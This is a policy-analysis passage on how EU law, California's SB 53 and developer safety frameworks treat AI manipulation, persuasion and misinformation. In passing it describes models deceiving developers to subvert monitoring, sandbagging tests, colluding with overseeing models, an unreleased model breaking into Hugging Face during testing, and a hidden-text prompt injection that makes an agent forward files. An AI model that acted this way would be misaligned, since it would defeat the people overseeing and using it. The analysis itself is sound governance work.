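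Sorting scenarios by setting is useful because each setting needs a different test. A developer can study a chatbot by having people talk to it and measuring how their views change. That test would help little with a false video that reaches millions of people, most of whom watch for a few seconds and can't reply. The developer would need to know the video's reach, which it can rarely learn before release. At the taskforce's next meeting, in July 2026, the AI Office explained how analysing real use after deployment can complement earlier tests, according to CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* (2026).

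### The ban on manipulative techniques

Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits some manipulation outright. It has applied since 2 February 2025 and covers AI systems of any size, so the makers of the small companion chatbot must comply even if they use little computing power. It binds businesses that use a system as well as those that sell it. A practice is prohibited only if all of the following conditions hold.

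1. The system uses a subliminal technique, which works below a person's awareness, or a "purposefully manipulative or deceptive" one.
2. The technique has the aim or the effect of materially distorting the behaviour of a person or group, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
3. It causes them to take a decision they would not otherwise have taken.
4. The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to, for that person, another person or a group.

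The first condition excludes most chatbot errors. A wrong answer about a medicine can distort a decision and cause serious harm, but it isn't a technique that anyone uses purposefully. According to a recital to the Act, the provider needn't have intended the harm. A company that deliberately used guilt to keep people online therefore couldn't defend itself by saying it only wanted more advertising revenue.

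The second and third conditions of Article 5 concern decisions, while the Code also covers beliefs. A campaign that convinced a million people that their government had staged a terrorist attack might meet the Code's definition even if none of them acted on that belief. Under Article 5, a regulator would have to identify decisions that the campaign had changed.

It is difficult to prove what one person would otherwise have decided, but experiments can help show whether a product changed decisions across a group. A regulator could compare the real product with a neutral version, as Sabour and colleagues did with their agents. The regulator would not need to know which customers were affected.

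The fourth condition excludes a good deal of manipulation. The chatbot that frightens a smoker into quitting with an invented scan result uses a deceptive technique, but the smoker benefits. The financial chatbot with a hidden commission is a closer case. If it talks a pensioner into putting all their savings into a bad fund, the harm is clearly significant, but a loss of €20 isn't. Because the provision refers to groups, a regulator could argue that a million €20 losses add up to significant harm.

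The ban requires both a harmful process and a harmful outcome, or at least a likely one. This test is hard to meet, but penalties can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is greater. The recital also protects ordinary advertising that complies with the law. Without limits like these, a court might have to decide whether each personalised advertisement was a prohibited technique.

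### Labels for deepfakes and AI-written text

Article 50 of the Act bans nothing, but it requires anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake to disclose that it is artificial. Purely personal use is exempt. The Act defines a deepfake as AI-generated or AI-altered image, audio or video that resembles real people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. This definition depends on how the content would seem to its audience, not on what the creator intended. For an obviously satirical or artistic work, such as a comedian's song in a prime minister's voice, the creator may make the disclosure in a way that doesn't spoil the work.

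AI-written text needs a label if it is published to inform the public on a matter of public interest. Text that a human has reviewed, or that is under editorial control, is exempt if a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. A newspaper that uses AI to draft its council reports can therefore publish them unlabelled after an editor has read them. A propaganda site with a real editor could apparently do the same, since the exemption doesn't depend on whether the text is true. The label is also a poor guide to an article's accuracy, because it indicates how the article was made.

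Article 50 also requires providers to ensure that people know when they are dealing with a chatbot, unless it is obvious, and to mark AI output in a way that software can detect. The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), a separate voluntary code, gives guidance on the marking.

The deepfake, text and chatbot disclosures apply from 2 August 2026, according to IDPC's *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content* (2026), a June notice from Malta's data protection regulator. When the Commission proposed amendments to the Act in November 2025, it sought extra time under Article 50 for machine-readable marks on systems already on the market, but not for visible deepfake labels.

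The duty to label deepfakes will mostly affect advertisers, campaigns and media companies that want to stay within the law, since fraudsters won't comply. It may still reduce fraud indirectly if people come to expect labels, but it may also harm people if they start to assume that anything without a label is real.

### California's narrower list

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). The Act requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish and follow a safety framework for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations. The framework must cover "catastrophic risk", which the Act defines in a way that does not include manipulation.

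AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a copy of the statute in a database of AI laws, gives the definition in full. A risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to or loss of property. The harm has to come from a single incident, and the model has to cause it in one of these ways:

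- It provides expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- Without meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The statute specifies that theft includes "theft by false pretense", which means getting someone's property by deceiving them. The list therefore covers scams, but only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight. It would not cover a scam in which a criminal directs the model at each step.

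The $1 billion threshold also excludes nearly every scam. Even a single incident that caused all the AI-related losses reported to the FBI in 2025 would have fallen below it. As with OpenAI's similar threshold, a million small frauds by one autonomous agent would reach it only if they counted as a single incident. The statute's definitions don't settle whether they would, and a developer would have an interest in counting them separately.

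False information is outside the definition however many people it harms. A model's mistake about a drug dose that killed 200 patients would far exceed the threshold for deaths but wouldn't match any item on the list. A human-run influence operation that led to a deadly riot wouldn't match any item either. The statute also excludes risks from information that is publicly available in similar form from a source other than an AI model.

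The law does cover models that deceive their developers. A developer must report an incident to the state within 15 days if a model uses deceptive techniques against the developer to subvert its controls or monitoring, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it doesn't count. The developer has no such duty when a model deceives the public, unless the deception leads to one of the listed harms. The law also forbids developers to make materially false statements about catastrophic risk, except reasonable statements made in good faith. In effect, it treats a company's honest mistakes differently from its lies, but it doesn't address either in the model's answers.

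The same event can therefore have very different consequences under each rule:

| Case | EU Code: harmful manipulation | AI Act: Article 5 ban | AI Act: Article 50 | California: catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot mistakenly gives voters the wrong election date | No, but a possible source of another risk | Probably not | Voters must know it is a chatbot | No |
| A covert campaign spreads the wrong date with AI-written posts | Yes, if it targets a large population | Possibly, if losing a vote is significant harm | Posts need a label unless an exception applies | No |
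| A caller with a cloned voice gets a minister to cancel a vaccine order | Yes, if an advanced model enables it | Probably, if serious illness is likely to follow | The audio needs a label | No |
| Unsupervised AI agents take $2 billion in romance scams | Probably | Yes | Victims must know they are talking to AI | Yes, if it counts as one incident |

California's approach is easier to apply than the EU's. A developer can count deaths and financial losses more easily than it can decide whether someone has strategically distorted a population's beliefs. Leaving out misinformation also avoids a dispute over whether the state is policing speech. But a developer can comply fully without ever testing whether its model manipulates people.

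The law also requires less of developers when they do find a risk. They must publish their thresholds, describe their safeguards and summarise their assessments, but the law doesn't set a level of risk at which they must hold a model back. Signatories of the EU Code agree not to release a model with unacceptable systemic risks, although they set the criteria themselves.

California's list is unlikely to grow automatically as evidence about manipulation improves. From January 2027, the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and of the developers the law covers. The department does not have to review the definition of catastrophic risk, so a legislator would probably have to propose adding manipulation.

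## What AI developers' safety frameworks include and leave out

EU rules require a company that sells an advanced model in Europe to assess manipulation, but Californian law does not require this of companies selling there. Anything more a company does about manipulation depends largely on its own safety framework. OpenAI tracked persuasion as a catastrophic risk from December 2023 until April 2025, when it dropped it. In May 2026 it listed manipulation in a separate document written to satisfy the new laws. Google added a manipulation threshold in September 2025 and has kept it.

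### OpenAI's four levels of persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) tracked four risks: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. The framework rated a model's persuasiveness by comparing its output with what people already produce. OpenAI reasoned that strong persuasion, such as a one-to-one conversation or a polished podcast, is rare because it takes people a lot of effort, whereas a model could produce anything up to its own level of persuasiveness at almost no cost.

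| Level | The model's content is as persuasive as | What OpenAI expected |
|---|---|---|
| Low | A low-quality article | Negligible impact, because such articles are already very common |
| Medium | Typical human content, such as an op-ed from a reputable news source or a conversation with a randomly chosen person | Significant help for biased journalism, get-out-the-vote campaigns, and ordinary scams and spear phishing |
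| High | A "country-wide change agent" | Possibly dramatic effects on elections |
| Critical | Content that could convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest | A powerful weapon for controlling nation states, extracting secrets and interfering with democracy |

Under these levels, OpenAI could release a model only if it scored medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it scored high or below. A model as persuasive as a country-wide change agent would have stayed inside the company until OpenAI found a way to limit what users could do with it.

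OpenAI also placed its tests for deception and social engineering under persuasion. That heading therefore covered both an honest op-ed and a phone call that tricks an employee into revealing a password. The risk levels measured only how strongly a model could influence people, so a model that reached "high" with accurate arguments would have faced the same restrictions as one that reached it by lying.

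Current models are probably above the medium benchmark. In experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, AI was more persuasive than randomly chosen laypeople and even champion debaters. Judging whether models reach "high" is much harder, because the definition gives no way to measure a country-wide change agent. Someone who changes a country usually has allies, a following and years of public attention, which a text chat with strangers can't reproduce. The lack of a measure was a serious weakness in the scale, since the line between medium and high decided whether OpenAI could release a model.

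### Why persuasion left the framework

The second version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracks three areas: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if it creates a risk that meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible:** OpenAI can identify a causal path from the capability to severe harm.
2. **Measurable:** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
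3. **Severe:** A plausible threat model leads to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage.
4. **Net new:** Nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale or cost or with those actors, using the tools available in about 2021.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable:** People feel the harm at once, or it is inevitable because no feasible measure would repair it.

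OpenAI wrote that persuasion risks "do not fit the criteria for inclusion", but did not say which criteria they fail. It mentioned its definition of severe harm in the same sentence, which suggests that severity was a large part of the reason. Yet the severity threshold had hardly changed, since the 2023 framework already defined catastrophic risk as hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, or the death or severe harm of many people. Either OpenAI had come to think persuasion less dangerous, or the new criteria excluded it.

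Parts of the former persuasion tests remain under other headings. Deception now appears under "undermining safeguards", alongside sabotage and collusion with the models that oversee a system. Social engineering appears under "long-range autonomy", which covers a model that carries out a long attack without human direction. The framework therefore still applies to a model that talks its way past a receptionist during a cyberattack, but not to a con artist who uses the model to write a script for the same conversation. It covers deceiving the developer's safeguards but not deceiving the public, and California's reporting rules make a similar distinction.

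Both headings are *research categories*, which OpenAI created for capabilities that don't meet all the criteria but could still cause or contribute to severe harm. OpenAI promises to develop threat models for these categories, improve measurement and publish summaries of its findings where feasible. It moved nuclear and radiological risks into this group partly because nobody can fully study nuclear weapons development outside a classified setting.

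OpenAI could have done the same with persuasion. The anonymous researcher quoted by Fortune defended the removal partly because persuasion is hard to evaluate before release. That is a good reason not to set a firm threshold, but the research categories exist for risks that are hard to measure. OpenAI said it would continue to study its models' persuasive abilities and their effects on users' emotional well-being. But because this work falls outside the framework, its Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that recommends whether to release a model, has no standing duty to review the results.

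### Applying the criteria to four harms

OpenAI has not published separate assessments of misinformation, disinformation, impersonation and phishing, so those in the table below are this report's interpretation of its criteria. "Plausible" and "severe" overlap, since both require a path to severe harm. The table therefore uses "plausible" for whether such a path exists at all and "severe" for how easily that harm would meet OpenAI's threshold.

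| Criterion | Misinformation | Disinformation | Impersonation | Phishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: a popular chatbot repeats a dangerous medical error | Yes: false reports set off mass violence | Yes: a cloned general's voice gives a false order | Yes: a stolen password opens the way to a power grid |
| Measurable | Error rates, but not the resulting deaths | Persuasiveness, but not spread | Whether people believe the fake, but not what they then do | Mostly: clicks and passwords entered |
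| Severe | Rarely | Possibly | Rarely | Only as part of a larger attack |
| Net new | Doubtful | Doubtful, except perhaps for cost | Probably, for live fake video calls | Yes for cheap personalised emails, no for generic ones |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Usually not | Usually not | Often | Often |

None of the four clearly meets all the criteria. Phishing comes closest, but its most dangerous uses already fall under cybersecurity, where OpenAI's "high" threshold covers models that can automate a whole cyberattack on a reasonably well-defended target. Fraud alone would be unlikely to count as severe, because losses from all internet crime reported to the FBI in 2025 were about $20 billion, and "hundreds of billions" reasonably means at least $200 billion.

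Whether a harm is "net new" depends on how it is described. Lies could decide an election long before AI, so "an election decided by lies" would not count. "One small agency running 70 fake newsrooms in 20 languages" might count, because OpenAI's wording covers cost, scale and the kind of actor involved. A company could therefore exclude a risk by describing its outcome broadly, or include it by describing the outcome narrowly.

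Misinformation and disinformation fall short mainly on speed, because much of their damage builds up over months. But a slow harm still meets the last criterion if nobody can feasibly repair it. Repair might not be feasible in a country where most people had stopped believing genuine recordings. The evidence that AI is leading toward such a loss of trust is still mostly expert opinion.

OpenAI applies the criteria with some flexibility in its case for tracking AI self-improvement, describing that risk as *potentially* irremediable, with consequences that are hard to predict. By the same standard, a model that could convince almost anyone to act against their own interest would arguably qualify. The better argument for treating the two risks differently is that OpenAI can measure self-improvement by comparing the pace of its own research with the pace in 2024, while there is no comparable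 test of whether a model could sway a country.

A framework based on capability thresholds could also miss a dangerous error rate, even if the company considered misinformation a severe risk. OpenAI tests for the most a determined adversary could get out of a model, so its testers use the model's strongest settings and a version that rarely refuses. But unintended errors occur in ordinary use, and testing a model at its strongest would probably understate how often it makes them there.

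### Manipulation returns in a second document

On 28 May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced its Frontier Governance Framework, which explains how its practices meet California's law and the EU Code. OpenAI therefore now recognises harmful manipulation as a risk the law requires it to manage, but still doesn't track it under its Preparedness Framework, which remains the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

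In the new document, OpenAI defines the risk as arising from "the strategic distortion of human behavior". Its examples are influence operations, election interference, and other coordinated campaigns to manipulate public opinion or undermine democratic processes. The list is open-ended, but every example concerns politics or public opinion. The Code's definition also covers beliefs and specifically mentions high-stakes decision-makers, while OpenAI's mentions neither. Using a cloned voice to get a health minister to cancel a vaccine order fits the Code's definition much better than OpenAI's.

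Mass romance scams also fit poorly. They distort people's behaviour according to a plan, but they aren't campaigns to shift public opinion. If an AI agent ran the scam by itself, it could fall under loss of control, which for OpenAI includes autonomous conduct that would be theft if a human did it. But if a criminal gang directed the model, the scam might have no clear place in the document.

OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm for its three other categories but not for manipulation. This matters for release decisions because OpenAI has committed not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable. It judges this partly by reviewing each category's capability tiers, but manipulation has none.

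OpenAI explains its lack of a manipulation tier by calling manipulation a nascent risk area and its own approach exploratory. But it also calls most of its loss-of-control tiers exploratory, and it still published three of them, with examples. The early state of the research therefore doesn't explain why OpenAI has no manipulation tier, even a provisional one.

Events in 2026 show how much difference a threshold can make. In August, OpenAI paused work on its Astra model after finding that the model might have reached the "critical" level for cybersecurity. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company also suspended about two weeks of training and put its largest training run on hold. It made new monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs, which requires roughly 20% more computing. In September, OpenAI's *Path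 to Astra* confirmed that Astra had reached the critical level. A persuasion experiment could not have triggered these measures, however alarming its result, because OpenAI's framework had no level for persuasion.

The other event behind these changes was a break-in by an unreleased OpenAI model, which got into Hugging Face's systems during testing. According to Constantin, OpenAI was not running its monitoring on that model because it had underestimated what the model could do. Monitoring customers for signs of an influence operation is different from monitoring a model during training, but a company could make the same mistake there. A company that prefers to monitor for manipulation after release still has to know what its model can do, and testing before release is one way to find out.

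OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, most of which dates from December 2023. On 17 November, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) still assessed the same three tracked categories, which did not include persuasion.

### Google's manipulation threshold

Google's framework sets *critical capability levels*, at which a model without added safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. In September 2025, Google announced an update that introduced a level for harmful manipulation (Google DeepMind, 2025). The current wording is in version 3.1 of the *Frontier Safety Framework* (Google, 2026), published on 17 April.

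A model reaches the level if, by interacting with people, it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in certain high-stakes settings, and if it is reasonable to expect additional harm on a severe scale compared with a world without generative AI. The harm condition is easier to meet than OpenAI's "net new" criterion, because a model that made a harm much more likely would count even if people could already cause that harm without AI.

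The words "over the course of interactions with the model" limit the definition to something like a conversation, and readers of an AI-written article don't interact with the model that wrote it. OpenAI's examples are campaigns, many of which rely on articles and posts, so the two companies use the same name for risks that only partly overlap. The table gives the author's reading of some earlier cases.

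| Case | OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework | Google's manipulation level |
|---|---|---|
| An agency runs 70 fake local news sites | Yes, as an influence operation | Poor fit, since readers don't talk to the model |
| A criminal's chatbot talks thousands of pensioners into worthless funds | Doubtful, since the aim isn't political | Yes, if finance is a high-stakes context and the losses are severe |
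| A model using a cloned voice persuades a minister to cancel a vaccine order | Doubtful, since it is a single call | Probably, if severe harm is likely to follow |
| A companion app uses guilt to keep lonely users online | Poor fit | Poor fit, unless the harm is severe and the app's owner counts as misusing the model |
| A chatbot mistakenly gives the wrong election date | No | No |

Google's framework doesn't list the high-stakes contexts, but likely candidates are public policy, finance and health, which Akbulut and colleagues covered in their experiments. Google also classes manipulation as a misuse risk, in which a "threat actor" uses the model to cause harm. A model that manipulated people for its own purposes would fit better under Google's separate misalignment heading, where the company checks whether models can evade oversight.

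Google tests a model with "early warning evaluations" before its first external release. It sets an alert threshold below the critical level, so it has time to respond before a later version reaches that level. If a model reaches the alert threshold, Google assesses how close the model is to the critical level and prepares a response. If it judges that the model is still far from the critical level and the risk is acceptable, it may move the alert threshold. Moving the threshold is reasonable when a test turns out to be too easy, but it gives the company a lot of discretion.

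Once a model reaches the critical level itself, Google has to develop safeguards and write a *safety case*, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable. An internal governance body must approve the safety case before Google releases the model externally, except for low-risk releases such as those to a few trusted testers. The body may consider whether other companies already offer equally capable models with weaker safeguards. This could matter a great deal for manipulation, because several companies' models already persuade people well. If each company treated the others' models as the baseline, each could conclude that releasing its own would add little risk.

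OpenAI has a similar provision with stricter conditions. It may relax its safeguards because of another developer's release only if it first confirms that the release has happened and publicly acknowledges the change, and if its safeguards remain more protective than the other developer's.

Google recommends "security level 2+" for models that reach the manipulation level. This means the second level of a scale developed by the research organisation RAND, plus protections against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups, such as background checks for staff with sensitive access and a team that watches for intruders around the clock. Google argues against more expensive security because manipulation does its damage relatively slowly and society can defend itself against large-scale misuse.

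In practice, this reasoning hasn't left manipulation with weaker protection than other kinds of misuse. Rijo (2026) reports in *Google raises security to level 2+ for 3 types of dangerous AI* that the same security level applies to manipulation, CBRN weapons and cyberattacks. Google recommends higher levels only for models that could greatly speed up AI research.

Below the critical level, Google gives manipulation less attention than some other risks. In April 2026, it introduced *tracked capability levels* for significant harms that fall short of severe, but only for CBRN weapons and misalignment. A model that enabled manipulation causing significant but not severe harm would therefore not reach any level. Google may add tracked levels for other risks later.

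Google calls the manipulation level exploratory and says it may change substantially. When Google released Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, it judged that the model had not reached the level, meaning it fell short of enabling severe harm. A model below the level may still be able to manipulate people, and Gemini 3 Pro did change beliefs and behaviour in Akbulut and colleagues' experiments.

A threshold can lead to a lot of work. For CBRN weapons alone, Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on threat modelling, assessments against both kinds of level, independent testing, and whether the model recognised tests and deliberately underperformed. Equivalent work on manipulation would require many human participants, because the number of manipulative phrases a model uses doesn't reliably predict how much it changes people's minds.

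### Other developers

Most other large developers have left persuasion out of the severe risks listed in their frameworks. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy acknowledged in October 2024 that highly persuasive models could be dangerous, but made no commitments about them because the company thought the capability was not yet understood well enough. Meta's February 2025 framework covered cybersecurity, chemical and biological risks. Microsoft's, published the same month, covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, offensive cyber operations, and advanced autonomy.

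xAI's August 2025 framework dealt with malicious use and loss of control. Under loss of control, it included a test of whether a model states things it doesn't believe. This is a test of deception, but a model could pass it and still manipulate people with true statements.

In their July 2025 framework, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing-based AI safety organisation, made large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation a separate risk area, alongside cyber offence, biological threats and loss of control. But the laboratory's later tests used other models as the targets, so they provide little evidence of how manipulation affects people.

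These companies revise their frameworks often, and the EU Code now matters more than the 2024 and 2025 lists. Anthropic, Microsoft and xAI all signed its safety chapter, so they have to assess harmful manipulation for their most advanced models, whatever their own lists include. The lists are similar partly because companies borrow from each other. OpenAI credits Meta's framework as one source of its five criteria, so a narrow definition of severe risk at one company can influence what another tracks.

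### Usage policies and threat teams

Developers rely on usage policies and threat teams to handle much of what their frameworks omit. The policies prohibit certain uses of a model, and the teams look for customers who violate them. OpenAI cited both when it removed persuasion from its framework, and Anthropic's threat team has stopped several influence operations early.

These measures can deal with harms far below any catastrophic threshold. A company doesn't have to show that thousands of people might die before it bans someone for using its model to run a small network of fake accounts.

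Monitoring works less well for private conversations, such as the romance-baiting dialogues that moderation filters failed to flag. Developers also can't monitor people who download a model and run it on their own computers.

Usage policies apply to customers, so they don't directly restrain a developer whose own chatbot manipulates people. If a company trained its chatbot to maximise the time people spend with it, and the chatbot learned to make them feel guilty for leaving, no customer would have broken a rule. The document that sets out how the model itself should behave is more relevant in such cases.

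OpenAI revised its Model Spec in the autumn of 2026. *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the five values at the core of the Spec, including honesty and support for human agency. In one example, someone is about to send an angry email. The model may point out that the person might regret it and help them reflect, but it shouldn't treat its guess about what they would eventually want as their decision. This is close to rational persuasion, because the model offers a reason and leaves the choice to the person.

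The revised Model Spec also lists "third-party manipulation" as a source of risk, but this means manipulation of the model, for example by hidden text on a web page that instructs an AI agent to forward someone's files. A reader who searched the document for "manipulation" might therefore find a rule about this risk instead of one that protects users from the model.

The Model Spec addresses what a model tends to do, which capability thresholds largely leave out, and its honesty principle applies to ordinary conversations as well as catastrophic cases. But it doesn't set a measured level of manipulation above which the company must withhold a model.

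Honest misinformation fits none of these arrangements well. When a chatbot gives the wrong dose of a medicine by mistake, no one has broken a usage policy and a threat team has no one to investigate. An honesty rule doesn't prevent the error either, because the error isn't deliberate deception. Reducing such errors takes ordinary work on accuracy. A developer may do this work very well, but its safety framework probably won't require it to delay a release if the work falls short.

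### The dispute over removing persuasion

In *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, the newsletter writer Mowshowitz objected that OpenAI had downgraded or excluded key risk areas. He acknowledged that some of his criticisms also apply to other developers, but did not accept this as an excuse. One of the experts Fortune quoted also thought the change was a mistake.

A more specific objection is that when OpenAI removed the category, it removed the high and critical levels of its 2023 scale as well as the lower ones. Even if the models of 2025 posed no catastrophic risk through persuasion, a later model might. A threshold is useful because a company commits to it before any model reaches it, when it has no finished product waiting for release. OpenAI would now have to notice that persuasion had become a severe risk, agree on a new threshold, and apply it to a model it might already want to sell.

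OpenAI replied that many of the problems with AI persuasion need societal solutions. It mentioned its work with C2PA, an industry group that develops standards for recording where content came from, and its support for state laws on content provenance in Florida and California. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) put deepfakes and content provenance in a section on resilience, next to AI literacy and changes in the workforce. The agenda's safety section covers frontier models and young people.

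Some evidence supports this view. Corrections undid the damage in Costello and colleagues' experiments on conspiracy theories, and in another experiment a chatbot was less persuasive when people were told it was meant to persuade them. If influence takes months to do serious harm, fact-checkers, schools and election officials have time to respond, which they would not have after the release of a pathogen.

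These remedies work less well when people have to decide quickly. A correction doesn't help someone who has already voted or transferred their savings. Provenance records can help expose a fake video, but a persuasive chatbot may be open about what it is. Society can prepare better for a persuasive model if somebody has measured how persuasive it is.

Google accepts much the same argument about slow harms and social defences, but uses it to decide how much security a manipulative model needs. It still keeps a threshold for manipulation and tests its models against it. A developer can support social remedies and also test its models, so the need for those remedies is a weak reason to drop manipulation from a framework.

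Including manipulation also has drawbacks. Akbulut and colleagues needed more than 10,000 participants for their studies, and a developer that releases a new model every few months might struggle to repeat them each time. A badly chosen threshold could also restrict a model for being good at honest persuasion, such as encouraging people to keep taking their medicine. A company might ignore a threshold as vague as "country-wide change agent" or interpret it to suit a release.

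OpenAI had a reasonable case for dropping its old persuasion levels, but a weak one for leaving persuasion out of its research categories. Including it would have committed the company to working on threat models and tests without requiring it to hold back any model on the basis of a poor measure. Thirteen months after the removal, OpenAI said it was still in the early stages of developing a way to assess harmful manipulation.
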